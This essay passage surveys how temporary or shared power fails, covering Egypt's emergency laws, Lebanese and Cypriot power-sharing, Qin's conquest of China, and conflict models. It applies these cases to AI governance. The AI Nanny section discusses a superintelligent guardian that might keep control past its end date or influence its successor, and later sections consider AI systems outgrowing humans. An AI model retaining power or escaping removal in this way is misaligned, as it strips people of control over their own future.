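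Egypt's emergency law always had an expiry date under President Mubarak, but he had it extended every few years. He promised to replace it with narrower anti-terrorism laws, but after bombers attacked the resort of Dahab in April 2006, he had it extended for two more years instead. In 2010 the government extended it again, saying it would use the law only against suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Human rights groups estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people were in long-term detention that year without charge or trial.

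Ending the state of emergency was a main demand of Egypt's 2011 revolution. The generals who replaced Mubarak said they would repeal the emergency law once protesters left the streets, but they widened it that September after a crowd attacked the Israeli embassy. They let the emergency expire in May 2012.

Egypt's 2014 constitution was meant to prevent a repetition. An emergency could last three months, and the government could renew it once if two-thirds of parliament agreed. President Sisi declared one in April 2017, after bombers attacked two churches. When the six months ran out, he declared another a few days later. The Washington Post (2017) called this a triumph for the security state. The constitution limited the length of each emergency but not the number, so the government could repeat the procedure until October 2021. Israeli law had a similar gap. Under a 1948 ordinance, emergency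 regulations expired after three months, but the state of emergency that authorised them had no expiry date and is still in force.

Sisi's decision not to renew Egypt's state of emergency in 2021 changed less than it seemed to. Emergency courts went on hearing cases they had already begun, and Fair Observer's *The Permanent State of Emergency in Egypt* (2021) argues that repression was getting worse. Sherif Mohy El Deen, in a paper for the Arab Reform Initiative, had argued that the 2017 declaration added nothing to the exceptional powers the state already used. If both are right, the state's power in practice hardly changed when the emergency began or when it ended.

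### How a temporary mandate grows

Mubarak's ministers decided whether Egypt was still in danger, and they controlled the police reports that outsiders would have needed to dispute this. Over time, police units, prison staff, judges and others also come to depend on an emergency power for their work. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways in which terrorism could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the larger apparatus and the populist politics are more dangerous than the emergency powers.

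New threats supply reasons to renew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious attack happens in any given year with probability p = 0.2, and that one attack during a term of T years is enough to justify another term. The power then lapses with probability

(1 − p)^T.

A six-month power lapses 89 per cent of the time, a three-year power 51 per cent, and a twenty-year power about 1 per cent. These figures exaggerate the difference, because by the time a long term ends, people may have forgotten an attack from its first year. A short term helps only if someone other than the holder of the power can refuse to renew it.

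The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of this process in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew like a ratchet, expanding in each war or depression and shrinking afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis, partly because people had got used to a larger state.

The United States after the Second World War provides evidence both for and against Higgs's ratchet thesis. Federal spending fell from about 41 per cent of GDP in 1945 to about 11 per cent in 1948, close to the level of just under 10 per cent in 1940. Rationing also ended. But employers still deduct income tax from wages, a system Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war. Spending later rose again, though the Cold War and new social programmes could explain that without a ratchet. The thesis therefore fits particular powers and habits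 better than it fits the size of government as a whole.

### Emergencies across many countries

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk of erosion in an ordinary year were 2 per cent, it would rise to about 3.2 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

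It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline, because a country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy. The fever in the title stands for an emergency that may be a symptom of the country's trouble and may also make it worse. Lührmann and Rooney's revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), explains that a leader who already wanted more power would declare an emergency because it lets him bypass democratic limits while appearing to respect the constitution.

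Leaders don't always need to declare an emergency to use emergency powers. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi has issued so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would leave this case out.

Many emergency powers from the COVID-19 pandemic ended. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and expired in March 2022. British ministers could lose a vote in Parliament or an election, and lockdowns hurt their own supporters, so they had little reason to keep the powers. Hungary's government, which had a two-thirds majority in parliament, ended its pandemic emergency at about the same time but replaced it with one justified by the war in Ukraine.

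### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian AI with an end date. It would delay the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence, until people understood how to make it go well. He argued that nobody can stop technology advancing, that small groups will be able to do ever more damage with it, and that human governments are too slow to watch them all. He thought a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so he suggested a temporary guardian instead. His academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a guardian that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

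The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

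Goertzel's Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. Its end date limits one guardian's term without restoring human control, which would depend on the next AI's goals. He also says that people could launch the Nanny again if nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years. After living under its protection for that long, they might find it hard to imagine refusing.

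### Who could enforce the date?

Manlius had to resign because the rest of Rome was stronger than he was. The Nanny's task is to keep any rival from becoming strong enough to challenge it, so if it kept control after 200 years, nobody could remove it. Goertzel relies instead on the end date being one of the Nanny's goals. An AI that wanted to leave on time would give up control without being forced to, as Sulla did.

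Goertzel reasonably argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to adopt others. If so, the AI Nanny would lack Caesar's motive for staying in power. Whether an AI could preserve its goals for centuries is a separate technical question.

But even a Nanny with stable goals might not give up power. A more intelligent AI is the kind of technology it has orders to prevent, so it would have to make an exception for its successor and judge which candidate was safe. It might reject every candidate in good faith. It could also design the successor itself and keep its influence after the handover, much as Emperor Shirakawa went on governing Japan after he abdicated.

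Goertzel concedes that specifying the Nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution. He wants the Nanny to stay open to suggestions that it has misread them, but admits that it could misread this instruction too. He answers "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

*Nanny AI*, an encyclopedia entry, reports a related objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any superintelligence friendly to humans. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier, because it doesn't have to keep its goals while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. That difference is real, but both projects need goals that mean what their designers intended. *First human upload as AI Nanny* likewise objects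 that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler system that would be more like humans.

The advantage of a fixed date over the condition Japan set for Korea is that the guardian doesn't have to judge whether its wards are ready. But the guardian must then leave even if the handover would be a disaster. If the designers add an exception for that case, somebody has to decide when it applies, and the guardian would know more about the danger than anyone else.

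### Dates that come early enough

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless reauthorised, perhaps after 20 years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The term could also be measured in "subjective" time, ending after a certain amount of computation. This would matter if AI systems did a century's worth of thinking and negotiating in one year, since a term of 20 calendar years would then cover 2,000 years' worth.

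MacAskill's successful example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join partly because they knew the first terms were temporary. But unlike these countries, people under an AI Nanny could not withhold their cooperation when the terms were renegotiated.

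He suggests similar terms for the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and perhaps the governance of a project to build human-level AI. But he also says that whoever runs a project that produces superintelligence may at some point determine what happens to the whole world. Whether to give power back would then be the project's own decision, and a review date after that point would be no more enforceable than the Nanny's. An earlier date could still be enforceable, because the project would still need chips and equipment from countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could refuse to supply them.

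A guardian could also be too weak to ignore its end date. An AI that controlled only the locks of virus laboratories would be easier to dismiss than one that controlled the world's robots, since people could cut off its electricity or replace the locks. But it would be much less able to stop a secret project elsewhere from building a dangerous superintelligence, and Goertzel wants a guardian mainly to prevent that.

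## Power-sharing in Lebanon and Cyprus

People could not make an AI guardian step down if it were strong enough to control the world. A plural order avoids this problem by never giving one party that much power. States have tried something similar through power-sharing, which reserves part of the government for each of several communities that distrust one another. Lebanon's first power-sharing settlement lasted from 1943 until civil war broke out in 1975, while the one in Cyprus collapsed after three years.

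### Six Christians to five Muslims

France governed Lebanon after the First World War and set its present borders in 1920. According to The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects*, in 1860 Christians made up 79 per cent of the smaller Ottoman province at the country's core. The new borders brought in many more Sunni and Shia Muslims.

As Lebanon became independent in 1943, its president, Bechara El Khoury, and its prime minister, Riad al-Solh, worked out an unwritten agreement called the National Pact. El Khoury was a Maronite, from the country's largest Christian community, and al-Solh was a Sunni. Under the pact, Christian leaders would stop looking to France for protection, and Muslim leaders would give up hopes of union with Syria. By custom, the president would be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Parliament would have six Christian deputies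 for every five Muslims.

The ratio came from the 1932 census. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) gives its total as 793,246 people, with six Christians to every five others. But the result depended on who counted as Lebanese, because about 250,000 registered citizens lived abroad, many of them Christians. Fanack's *Population of Lebanon* puts the Christian share in 1932 at about 53 per cent, and An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) puts it at 58.7 per cent. Rania Maktabi, a scholar quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, argues that the country's Muslim majority "did not primarily evolve over time". If she is right, the ratio favoured Christians from the start, and later population growth only widened the gap.

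### No second census

Lebanon has not held an official census since 1932. Country Studies describes this as a deliberate choice, because Christians feared losing their privileges after a new count. Fanack reports unofficial figures for 1956 that still put Christians at 54 per cent of the population, almost exactly their share of parliamentary seats. But An-Nahar reports that since 1932 the number of Christians has grown by about 175 per cent and the number of Muslims by about 785 per cent, which would now leave Christians at a little under a third of citizens.

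Avoiding a census postponed an argument that Christian leaders expected to lose. It also left the two sides without an agreed figure to bargain over, so each could believe the estimate that suited it.

The first serious crisis came in 1958. President Camille Chamoun had sided with the West, while many Muslims admired Egypt's president, Nasser, who had just united his country with Syria. Chamoun's opponents also accused him of rigging an election and planning to stay on for a second term. They took up arms in May, and American marines landed in July. The army commander, Fuad Chehab, had largely kept his troops out of the fighting for fear that they would split by religion, and both sides accepted him as the next president. He gave Muslims more civil service posts but did not change the six-to-five ratio.

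If the figures for 1956 are roughly right, a shift in population can't explain this crisis. The quarrel was mainly about the pact's other half, the promise that neither community would tie the country to an outside power.

### Did outsiders break the settlement?

By the 1970s Muslim and left-wing parties were demanding a larger share of power or an end to religious quotas. Lebanon had also become the main base of the Palestine Liberation Organization. A 1969 agreement let Palestinian guerrillas fight Israel from Lebanese soil, and thousands more arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. The civil war began in April 1975, when Christian gunmen attacked a bus carrying Palestinians through a Beirut suburb. Syria sent in its army the next year, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982.

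Canopy Forum's *The Unmelting Lebanese National Pot* argues that Lebanese power-sharing worked well when the region was calm and failed when it was not. Early in the civil war, in February 1976, President Suleiman Frangieh, with Syrian backing, proposed replacing the six-to-five ratio of Christian to Muslim deputies with equal numbers. The war continued until 1990 and ended on much the same terms. This supports that argument, since the ratio can't have been the only obstacle to peace. However, equal seats fell well short of what the left-wing leader Kamal Jumblatt wanted, which was to abolish the quotas.

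Outside pressure alone doesn't explain the collapse either, because Jordan faced the same Palestinian guerrillas and defeated them. Its king could order his army to attack. Lebanon's Maronite president needed the agreement of a Sunni prime minister. When the army clashed with guerrillas in 1969, Prime Minister Rashid Karami resigned, leaving the country without a proper government for about seven months. Muslims who resented their share of power also had reason to see the Palestinians as allies. The guerrillas and neighbouring states probably explain the war's timing, but the settlement had left the state unable to respond to them.

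In 1989 Lebanese deputies met at Taif in Saudi Arabia and agreed to divide parliament's seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and to move much of the president's power to the prime minister and cabinet. Rosiny (2015) treats Taif as a model for moving from "sticky" guarantees towards cooperation between communities, because the agreement made ending religious quotas a national goal. But it set no deadline, and the quotas are still in place.

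Syria supervised the new settlement with its own troops until 2005. Three years after they left, Hezbollah, a Shia party that had kept its weapons after the civil war, briefly seized much of west Beirut. A deal at Doha then gave its alliance enough cabinet seats to block major decisions, so once again power shifted only after fighting. In *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement*, Bahout (2016) nevertheless credits the system with helping to keep the country at peace, even as the system was breaking down.

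### Three years in Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, when Greek Cypriots were nearly four-fifths of the population and Turkish Cypriots a little under a fifth. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots had wanted partition. Greece and Turkey negotiated the main terms of the constitution, which provided for neither union nor partition.

The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and either could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots had 30 per cent of cabinet seats, parliamentary seats and civil service posts, and 40 per cent of the planned army. Tax laws needed a majority among each community's deputies. The constitution's basic articles could never change, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed them.

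Turkish Cypriots soon complained that the government was too slow to fill their civil service quota. Their deputies retaliated by refusing to renew the tax laws, which left the state without any for several months. The vice-president vetoed a plan for an army of mixed units, so Cyprus never built the army its constitution described, and both communities armed in secret. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which is not a neutral source, says that the head of the constitutional court resigned in 1963 because President Makarios had said he would ignore its ruling on separate town councils.

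On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional amendments. They would have abolished both vetoes and the separate majorities, and cut Turkish Cypriots' quotas to match their share of the population. According to UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force on the island, he argued that the constitution made it harder to run the state and was driving the communities further apart. Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots rejected the proposals. According to a Cyprus Mail chronology, fighting broke out on 21 December, and by 30 December a ceasefire line divided the capital. The Turkish Cypriots then left the government, though they say Greek Cypriots forced them out.

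The population had hardly changed in three years. The settlement failed because the larger community had never accepted it and believed it could impose something better. *Revisiting Cyprus 1963-4* (Mallinson, 2024) argues that the British Foreign Office promoted and worked on the amendments, though it denied this. But Makarios had his own reasons for wanting them, and he could not get them legally while Turkish Cypriots had a veto. Once the Turkish Cypriots were out of the government, he no longer needed their consent. A doctoral thesis by Varnava (2015) places the implementation of the thirteen points between 1964 and 1967.

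### What the statistics can show

Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and the island has been divided ever since. The 1960 constitution is technically still in force. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, points out that because of this, a widely used dataset ranks Cyprus among the best examples of shared central government from 1975 to 2010, even though no Turkish Cypriots took part in that government. Statistical studies of power-sharing often measure formal rules, which may reveal little about who governs.

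The best-known positive result comes from *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003), which studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement shared or divided more of four kinds of power (political, territorial, military and economic). *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), by the same researchers, examined 16 agreements with military provisions and found better prospects for peace where the parties carried those provisions out in full.

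Enemies who already trust each other a little may find it easier to sign a detailed agreement and to carry it out, in which case the trust could explain both the agreement and the peace. Thirty-eight cases are too few to rule this out. Sambanis warns that studies comparing countries generally can't separate the effect of power-sharing from that of its causes. Researchers also disagree about what counts as power-sharing after civil war, and for roughly the same period after 1945, one study lists nine cases and another more than thirty.

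In *Sustainable Peace*, Roeder and Rothchild accept that power-sharing can help end a war but argue that it makes peace and democracy harder to consolidate later. They prefer power-dividing, which gives different decisions to separate bodies with different majorities, roughly as in the United States, and reserves no office for any ethnic group. According to student notes on Wikisum, Roeder's statistical chapter associates power-dividing institutions with less ethnic violence and less escalation.

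In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues help explain why the findings conflict. They combined data on formal rules from 1975 to 2010 with data on which ethnic groups actually held power, and counted a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Rules requiring inclusion brought more groups into government. With more groups included, excluded groups rebelled less often, but partners in government fought each other more often. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall risk of ethnic civil war did not clearly change. They cite Lebanon in 1975 as an example of partners fighting each other.

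They also cite research by Jarstad and Nilsson, which found that parties carry out about 75 per cent of the political pacts they sign, 55 per cent of territorial ones and only 34.5 per cent of military ones. The gap makes sense, because a party that has given up a ministry can leave the government and resume fighting, which is much harder for a party that has given up its army.

Sambanis, Bormann and Toukan found that granting rebels regional autonomy after a war was associated with a higher risk of renewed fighting if foreigners had backed the rebels, and a lower risk if foreigners had backed the government. A group with a foreign patron may expect better terms later. But the estimates are sensitive to how researchers classify wars. When Sambanis substituted a different list of conflicts in another prominent study, the results changed greatly.

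### Belgium's repeated renegotiation

Belgium hasn't had a civil war, so studies of settlements after civil war leave it out. Dutch speakers, mostly in Flanders in the north, are about 60 per cent of the population. French speakers nevertheless dominated the state for generations after its foundation in 1830, and their southern region, Wallonia, had much of the country's coal and steel industries. By the 1960s those industries were declining and Flanders had overtaken Wallonia in output per person.

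Belgium responded by changing its constitution in 1970. The cabinet had to have equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister. The most sensitive laws needed a majority in each language group in parliament, as well as two-thirds of all votes. Each side could therefore block a change it disliked, as in Cyprus, but the two sides could also trade concessions, because Flemish politicians wanted control over language and culture, while Walloons wanted control over economic policy to rescue their industries.

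Five more rounds of reform followed. Belgium formally became a federation in 1993, and the latest round took place between 2011 and 2014. The process is slow. After the 2010 election, politicians took 541 days to form a government, partly because they could not agree on the next reform. Public services kept running because the regions had their own governments and the old federal ministers stayed on as caretakers.

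Belgium also had advantages that Lebanon and Cyprus lacked. Neither community had a militia, no neighbour was arming either of them, and splitting the country would have meant deciding who got Brussels, a mostly French-speaking city surrounded by Flanders. Nearly every reform moved powers from the national government to the regions or language communities. Belgium has kept its name and monarchy, but its two main communities now decide much less together than they did in 1970.

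### When strength shifts

When shares of power are fixed, a shrinking community keeps its place, but the others have more and more reason to overturn the settlement. Lebanon's Christians still hold half the seats in parliament, though they are perhaps a third of the citizens. One reason is that after 2005 the main Sunni and Shia parties led rival alliances, and each needed Christian partners. A weak party can keep more than its strength would justify as long as stronger parties compete for its support.

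A veto can protect a minority as long as the majority would rather accept it than break the rules. But it doesn't make the minority stronger, and each use gives the majority another reason to abolish it. Vetoes can also prevent a state from acting when it needs to, as happened in Lebanon when the government could not decide what to do about the guerrillas.

Revision by consent works if both sides gain from the change. If one side keeps losing strength, it has good reason to refuse, as Lebanon's Christian leaders refused a census. An automatic rule can get around this. The United States failed to redistribute seats in its House of Representatives after the 1920 census, largely because rural areas stood to lose them. In 1929 Congress passed a law that made later redistributions automatic. But such a rule needs a measure that everyone accepts, and in Lebanon it would have taken seats from the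 Christians at every count.

Designers of power-sharing must also choose whether to name the groups in advance or let voters decide which groups share power. Critics fear that naming groups keeps people divided. Juon (2025), in *The long-term consequences of power-sharing for ethnic salience*, argues that rules that name ethnic groups keep people aware of those groups, but that actually sharing power reduces the inequalities that make ethnicity matter. Bogaards (2026), in *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations*, thinks critics have exaggerated the faults of naming groups.

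If humans shared power with several AI systems, the rules would probably have to reserve seats for humans by name. AI systems could copy themselves much faster than any population grows, so elections or formulas based on numbers or ability could soon leave humans with almost no seats. Renegotiating the arrangement, as Belgium has done, would be safer only while humans still had something to trade. With a fixed share, humans would be in a position like that of Lebanon's Christians, and their seats would lose much of their value once rival AI systems no longer needed human support against each other.

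## Rival states in ancient China and modern Europe

Unlike Lebanon's communities, independent states have no government above them, so the strongest can rule the rest unless they can resist it. According to balance-of-power theory, an old and influential idea in international relations, they usually can, because states that fear a would-be conqueror join forces or build up their own strength. Modern Europe seems to support the theory, since nobody conquered all of it. In ancient China, however, the state of Qin had absorbed all its rivals by 221 BC.

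### How Qin absorbed its rivals

Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. For about three centuries the Chinese states behaved much as the theory predicts. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped Chu, a southern power, in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. When Wei attacked its neighbours in the 350s and 340s, Qi intervened and defeated it. An observer in 340 BC would have had good reason to call this system of rival states an attractor.

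Qin lay in the far west and had recently lost valuable land to Wei. From 356 BC its rulers reorganised the state. They replaced the nobles in the administration with officials appointed on merit. They also set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that let the court reach individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed away most of what he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers could earn land and servants for a victory but faced torture or death for deserting. Qin took most of these measures from its rivals and applied them more thoroughly.

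Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Its opponents responded with an alliance only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight.

The other six leading states failed to unite partly because each wanted land for itself. By Hui's count, 27 of the 95 wars included fighting among the six. Qin also didn't look like the main danger for decades, because Qi was stronger until about 288 BC. Qin encouraged the others to turn on Qi, and in 284 an alliance crushed it. Only then was Qin clearly the greatest threat, and nearly all the others had already suffered heavy defeats. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes a similar pattern in systems of three powers, where the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest but race to prey on any power that suddenly declines.

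Qin also used bribery and deceit. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin gave it only six li. The king of Chu attacked in anger and lost 600 li of his own territory. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. Some of these stories may be exaggerated, since much of what we know about Qin comes from historians working under the dynasty that replaced it.

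Qin held about half the territory in the system by 257 BC, but Hui thinks its victory became more or less inevitable only after the general's dismissal ten years later. Qin had advanced in small steps, using each piece of land as a base for taking the next, and had killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover. The final conquests took only nine years, from 230 to 221 BC. The conquered states had central administrations, which Qin could convert into prefectures.

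The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire. China later split again for long periods, but a single empire eventually returned each time. The system of rival states had restored itself for three centuries, but the single empire that replaced it proved better at doing so.

### Why no European state did the same

Hui argues that Europe's early contenders, France and the Habsburg dynasty, raised large armies in ways that weakened their own states. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took control of future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept much of the revenue. Both powers could defeat weaker neighbours but rarely had the administration to hold conquered territory or raise revenue from it.

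The French Revolution ended much of this. France introduced universal conscription and a national tax system, and Napoleon used them to conquer much of the continent. But when he invaded Russia in 1812 with 600,000 men, his allies supplied half of them. The king of Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu from his own population, even though all the Chinese states together had only about 20 million people and France had about 25 million.

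Napoleon's allies could change sides, as Prussia and Austria did. He needed defeated states as allies, so he couldn't destroy their armies as Qin had. Britain's government could borrow efficiently, which let it pay his enemies to keep fighting. While Qin's reforms had looked like a backward state catching up, France's were so new that they alarmed everyone at once.

Other scholars explain the contrast by geography, military technology or culture. Hui replies that China also had mountain ranges and great rivers, that ancient weapons can hardly have favoured conquest more than artillery did, and that the kingdoms of Christian Europe shared a civilisation, as the Chinese states did. Her reply on geography is the least convincing, because no Chinese river protected a state as well as the sea protected Britain, whose navy and money survived every French victory on land.

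The political scientist John Vasquez argues that Napoleon failed because he expanded too far, not because other states balanced against him. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule a whole system of states must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so the question is how and when. That seems right, but ancient China and modern Europe differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

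Some critics also deny that war automatically makes states stronger. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*, Hui suggests treating such criticisms as descriptions of when her kind of argument holds. This makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, because a case that doesn't fit can be explained by adding another condition.

### Balance and dominance in other systems

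In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked beyond modern Europe to find out whether China or Europe was the exception. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), sets out the method and contains eight case studies. These range from the Assyrian Empire to East Asia between 1300 and 1900, and include ancient India, Greece, Rome and the Americas.

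The researchers counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check a power that might dominate the whole system, not if it joined that power against a local rival. They classed a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some independent neighbours remained. In the case studies, one state came to dominate "over and over again". The researchers then took a larger set of systems and counted the decades each spent with one leading power, two or several. Across more than forty systems and 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was unusual in never having a single dominant power, according to a summary by Oxford University Press (2019).

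The even split is better evidence than the eight case studies, because several of those are about famous empires. It isn't independent support for Hui, who co-wrote the article and wrote the book's chapter on China, but it is enough to reject the idea that orders with several rival powers normally restore themselves.

Dominant states did not always annex weaker ones. The book defines hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and treats Korea and Vietnam as subordinate to China under the Ming dynasty, although Korea kept its own kings throughout. A weaker party may therefore survive for centuries after a balance of power ends, but on terms that the dominant power can change.

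Kaufman and colleagues also describe the argument that new powers on Europe's edges, most notably Russia and the United States, kept entering the system in time to stop a conqueror. A system that covers the whole Earth has no outside powers to join it. New AI developers could still emerge within it, unless the leader controlled the chips and electricity they would need.

### When a 10 per cent lead grows

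The economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled the breakdown of plural orders in a 1995 paper on anarchy, by which he meant competition without a common ruler. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting. If two rivals put in fighting efforts F₁ and F₂, they win shares p₁ and p₂ of the disputed resources, where

p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)^m.

The exponent m measures how decisive conflict is. When m is low, for example where fortifications are strong, a stronger army gains only a little more than a weaker one. When m is high, an army with a small advantage wins nearly everything.

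Suppose two states always spend the same proportion of their resources on fighting, one starts with 10 per cent more resources than the other, and everything is in dispute in every round. The ratio of the stronger state's resources to the weaker state's then changes as follows.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
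| 3 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 21.11 |

If m is below 1, the lead fades and the plural order recovers, but if m is above 1, even a small lead grows. In that case, the stronger state has 21 times as much as the weaker one after five rounds.

Hirshleifer adds that every party's income must stay above subsistence. In the model, two equal rivals who each choose their best response to the other spend a proportion m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, which is a third when m is 0.5 and about 82 per cent when m is 0.9. An order can therefore fail even when m is below 1, because fighting leaves the rivals too little to live on.

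A state that permanently mobilises more of its resources, as Qin did, has a lasting advantage. If it always devotes a 10 per cent larger share to fighting than its rival does, its resources settle at (1.1)^(m/(1 − m)) times the rival's. That ratio is 1.1 when m is 0.5 and about 2.4 when m is 0.9.

The model leaves out alliances and assumes that a winner can immediately use whatever it captures. Qin could do this fairly well because its officials could tax and conscript a conquered population. The Habsburgs often could not, so their victories added less to their strength. This suggests that how decisive conflict is depends on government as well as weapons.

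### Would AI make conflict more decisive?

AI could raise m in several ways. If one side's systems broke through the other's computer defences, they might disable its communications and weapons within hours. A tactic that worked for one drone could spread to a million others overnight. AI officials could also govern a conquered country without local collaborators, which would remove one of the main difficulties of conquest.

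Nuclear weapons, by contrast, help weaker states deter stronger ones. A country with a few dozen warheads that would survive a first strike can do terrible damage to an opponent ten times as strong. AI might weaken this deterrent by finding hidden submarines, or strengthen it by protecting the communications that a retaliatory strike depends on. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders if they can repair the flaws first. It is too early to say which effects will be larger.

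Economic growth changes the ratio of efforts, not m. If one side puts in 100 times as much effort as the other and m is 0.5, it wins ten times as much, so the weaker side keeps about 9 per cent of the disputed resources. If m is 2, the weaker side keeps about 0.01 per cent. Humans much weaker than the AI systems around them could perhaps live well on 9 per cent of a very rich world, so strong defences would be worth more to them than keeping pace with those systems.

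### Outgrowing the world without a war

A country might come to dominate its rivals without fighting them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output by growing faster than everyone else. It sets aside whether others would use force to prevent this.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and these would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration, but illustrates the idea with the equation

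Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace. Take two economies that don't trade, with starting sizes of 1.1 and 1, and let k be 0.01 a year. The larger one's lead grows from 10 to 22 per cent after 50 years. After 80 years it is 1.8 times as large as the other, and after 90 years 11 times. Output in the equation soon becomes infinite, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.

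Countries that trade freely with each other grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks a leader could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the United States and its allies already produce over half.

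No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. Forethought replies that if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and soon recover. But the losses might not be equal, and a leader in AI would be especially vulnerable to a chip shortage.

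Forethought gives more weight to the spread of technology. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as China and Japan did during the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad. They might help a German factory build better robots, for example, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined, well-coordinated effort. It thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

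Copying might be too slow to stop the leader from pulling further ahead. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that spies and leakers work at human speed, while the leader would progress faster. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists starting downhill, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. With growth of 3 per cent a year, a country two years behind has an economy about 6 per cent smaller than the leader's. If output doubles every year, the same delay leaves it with a quarter of the leader's output. However, the followers' own AI systems could shorten the delay by speeding up copying.

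### Could the others unite in time?

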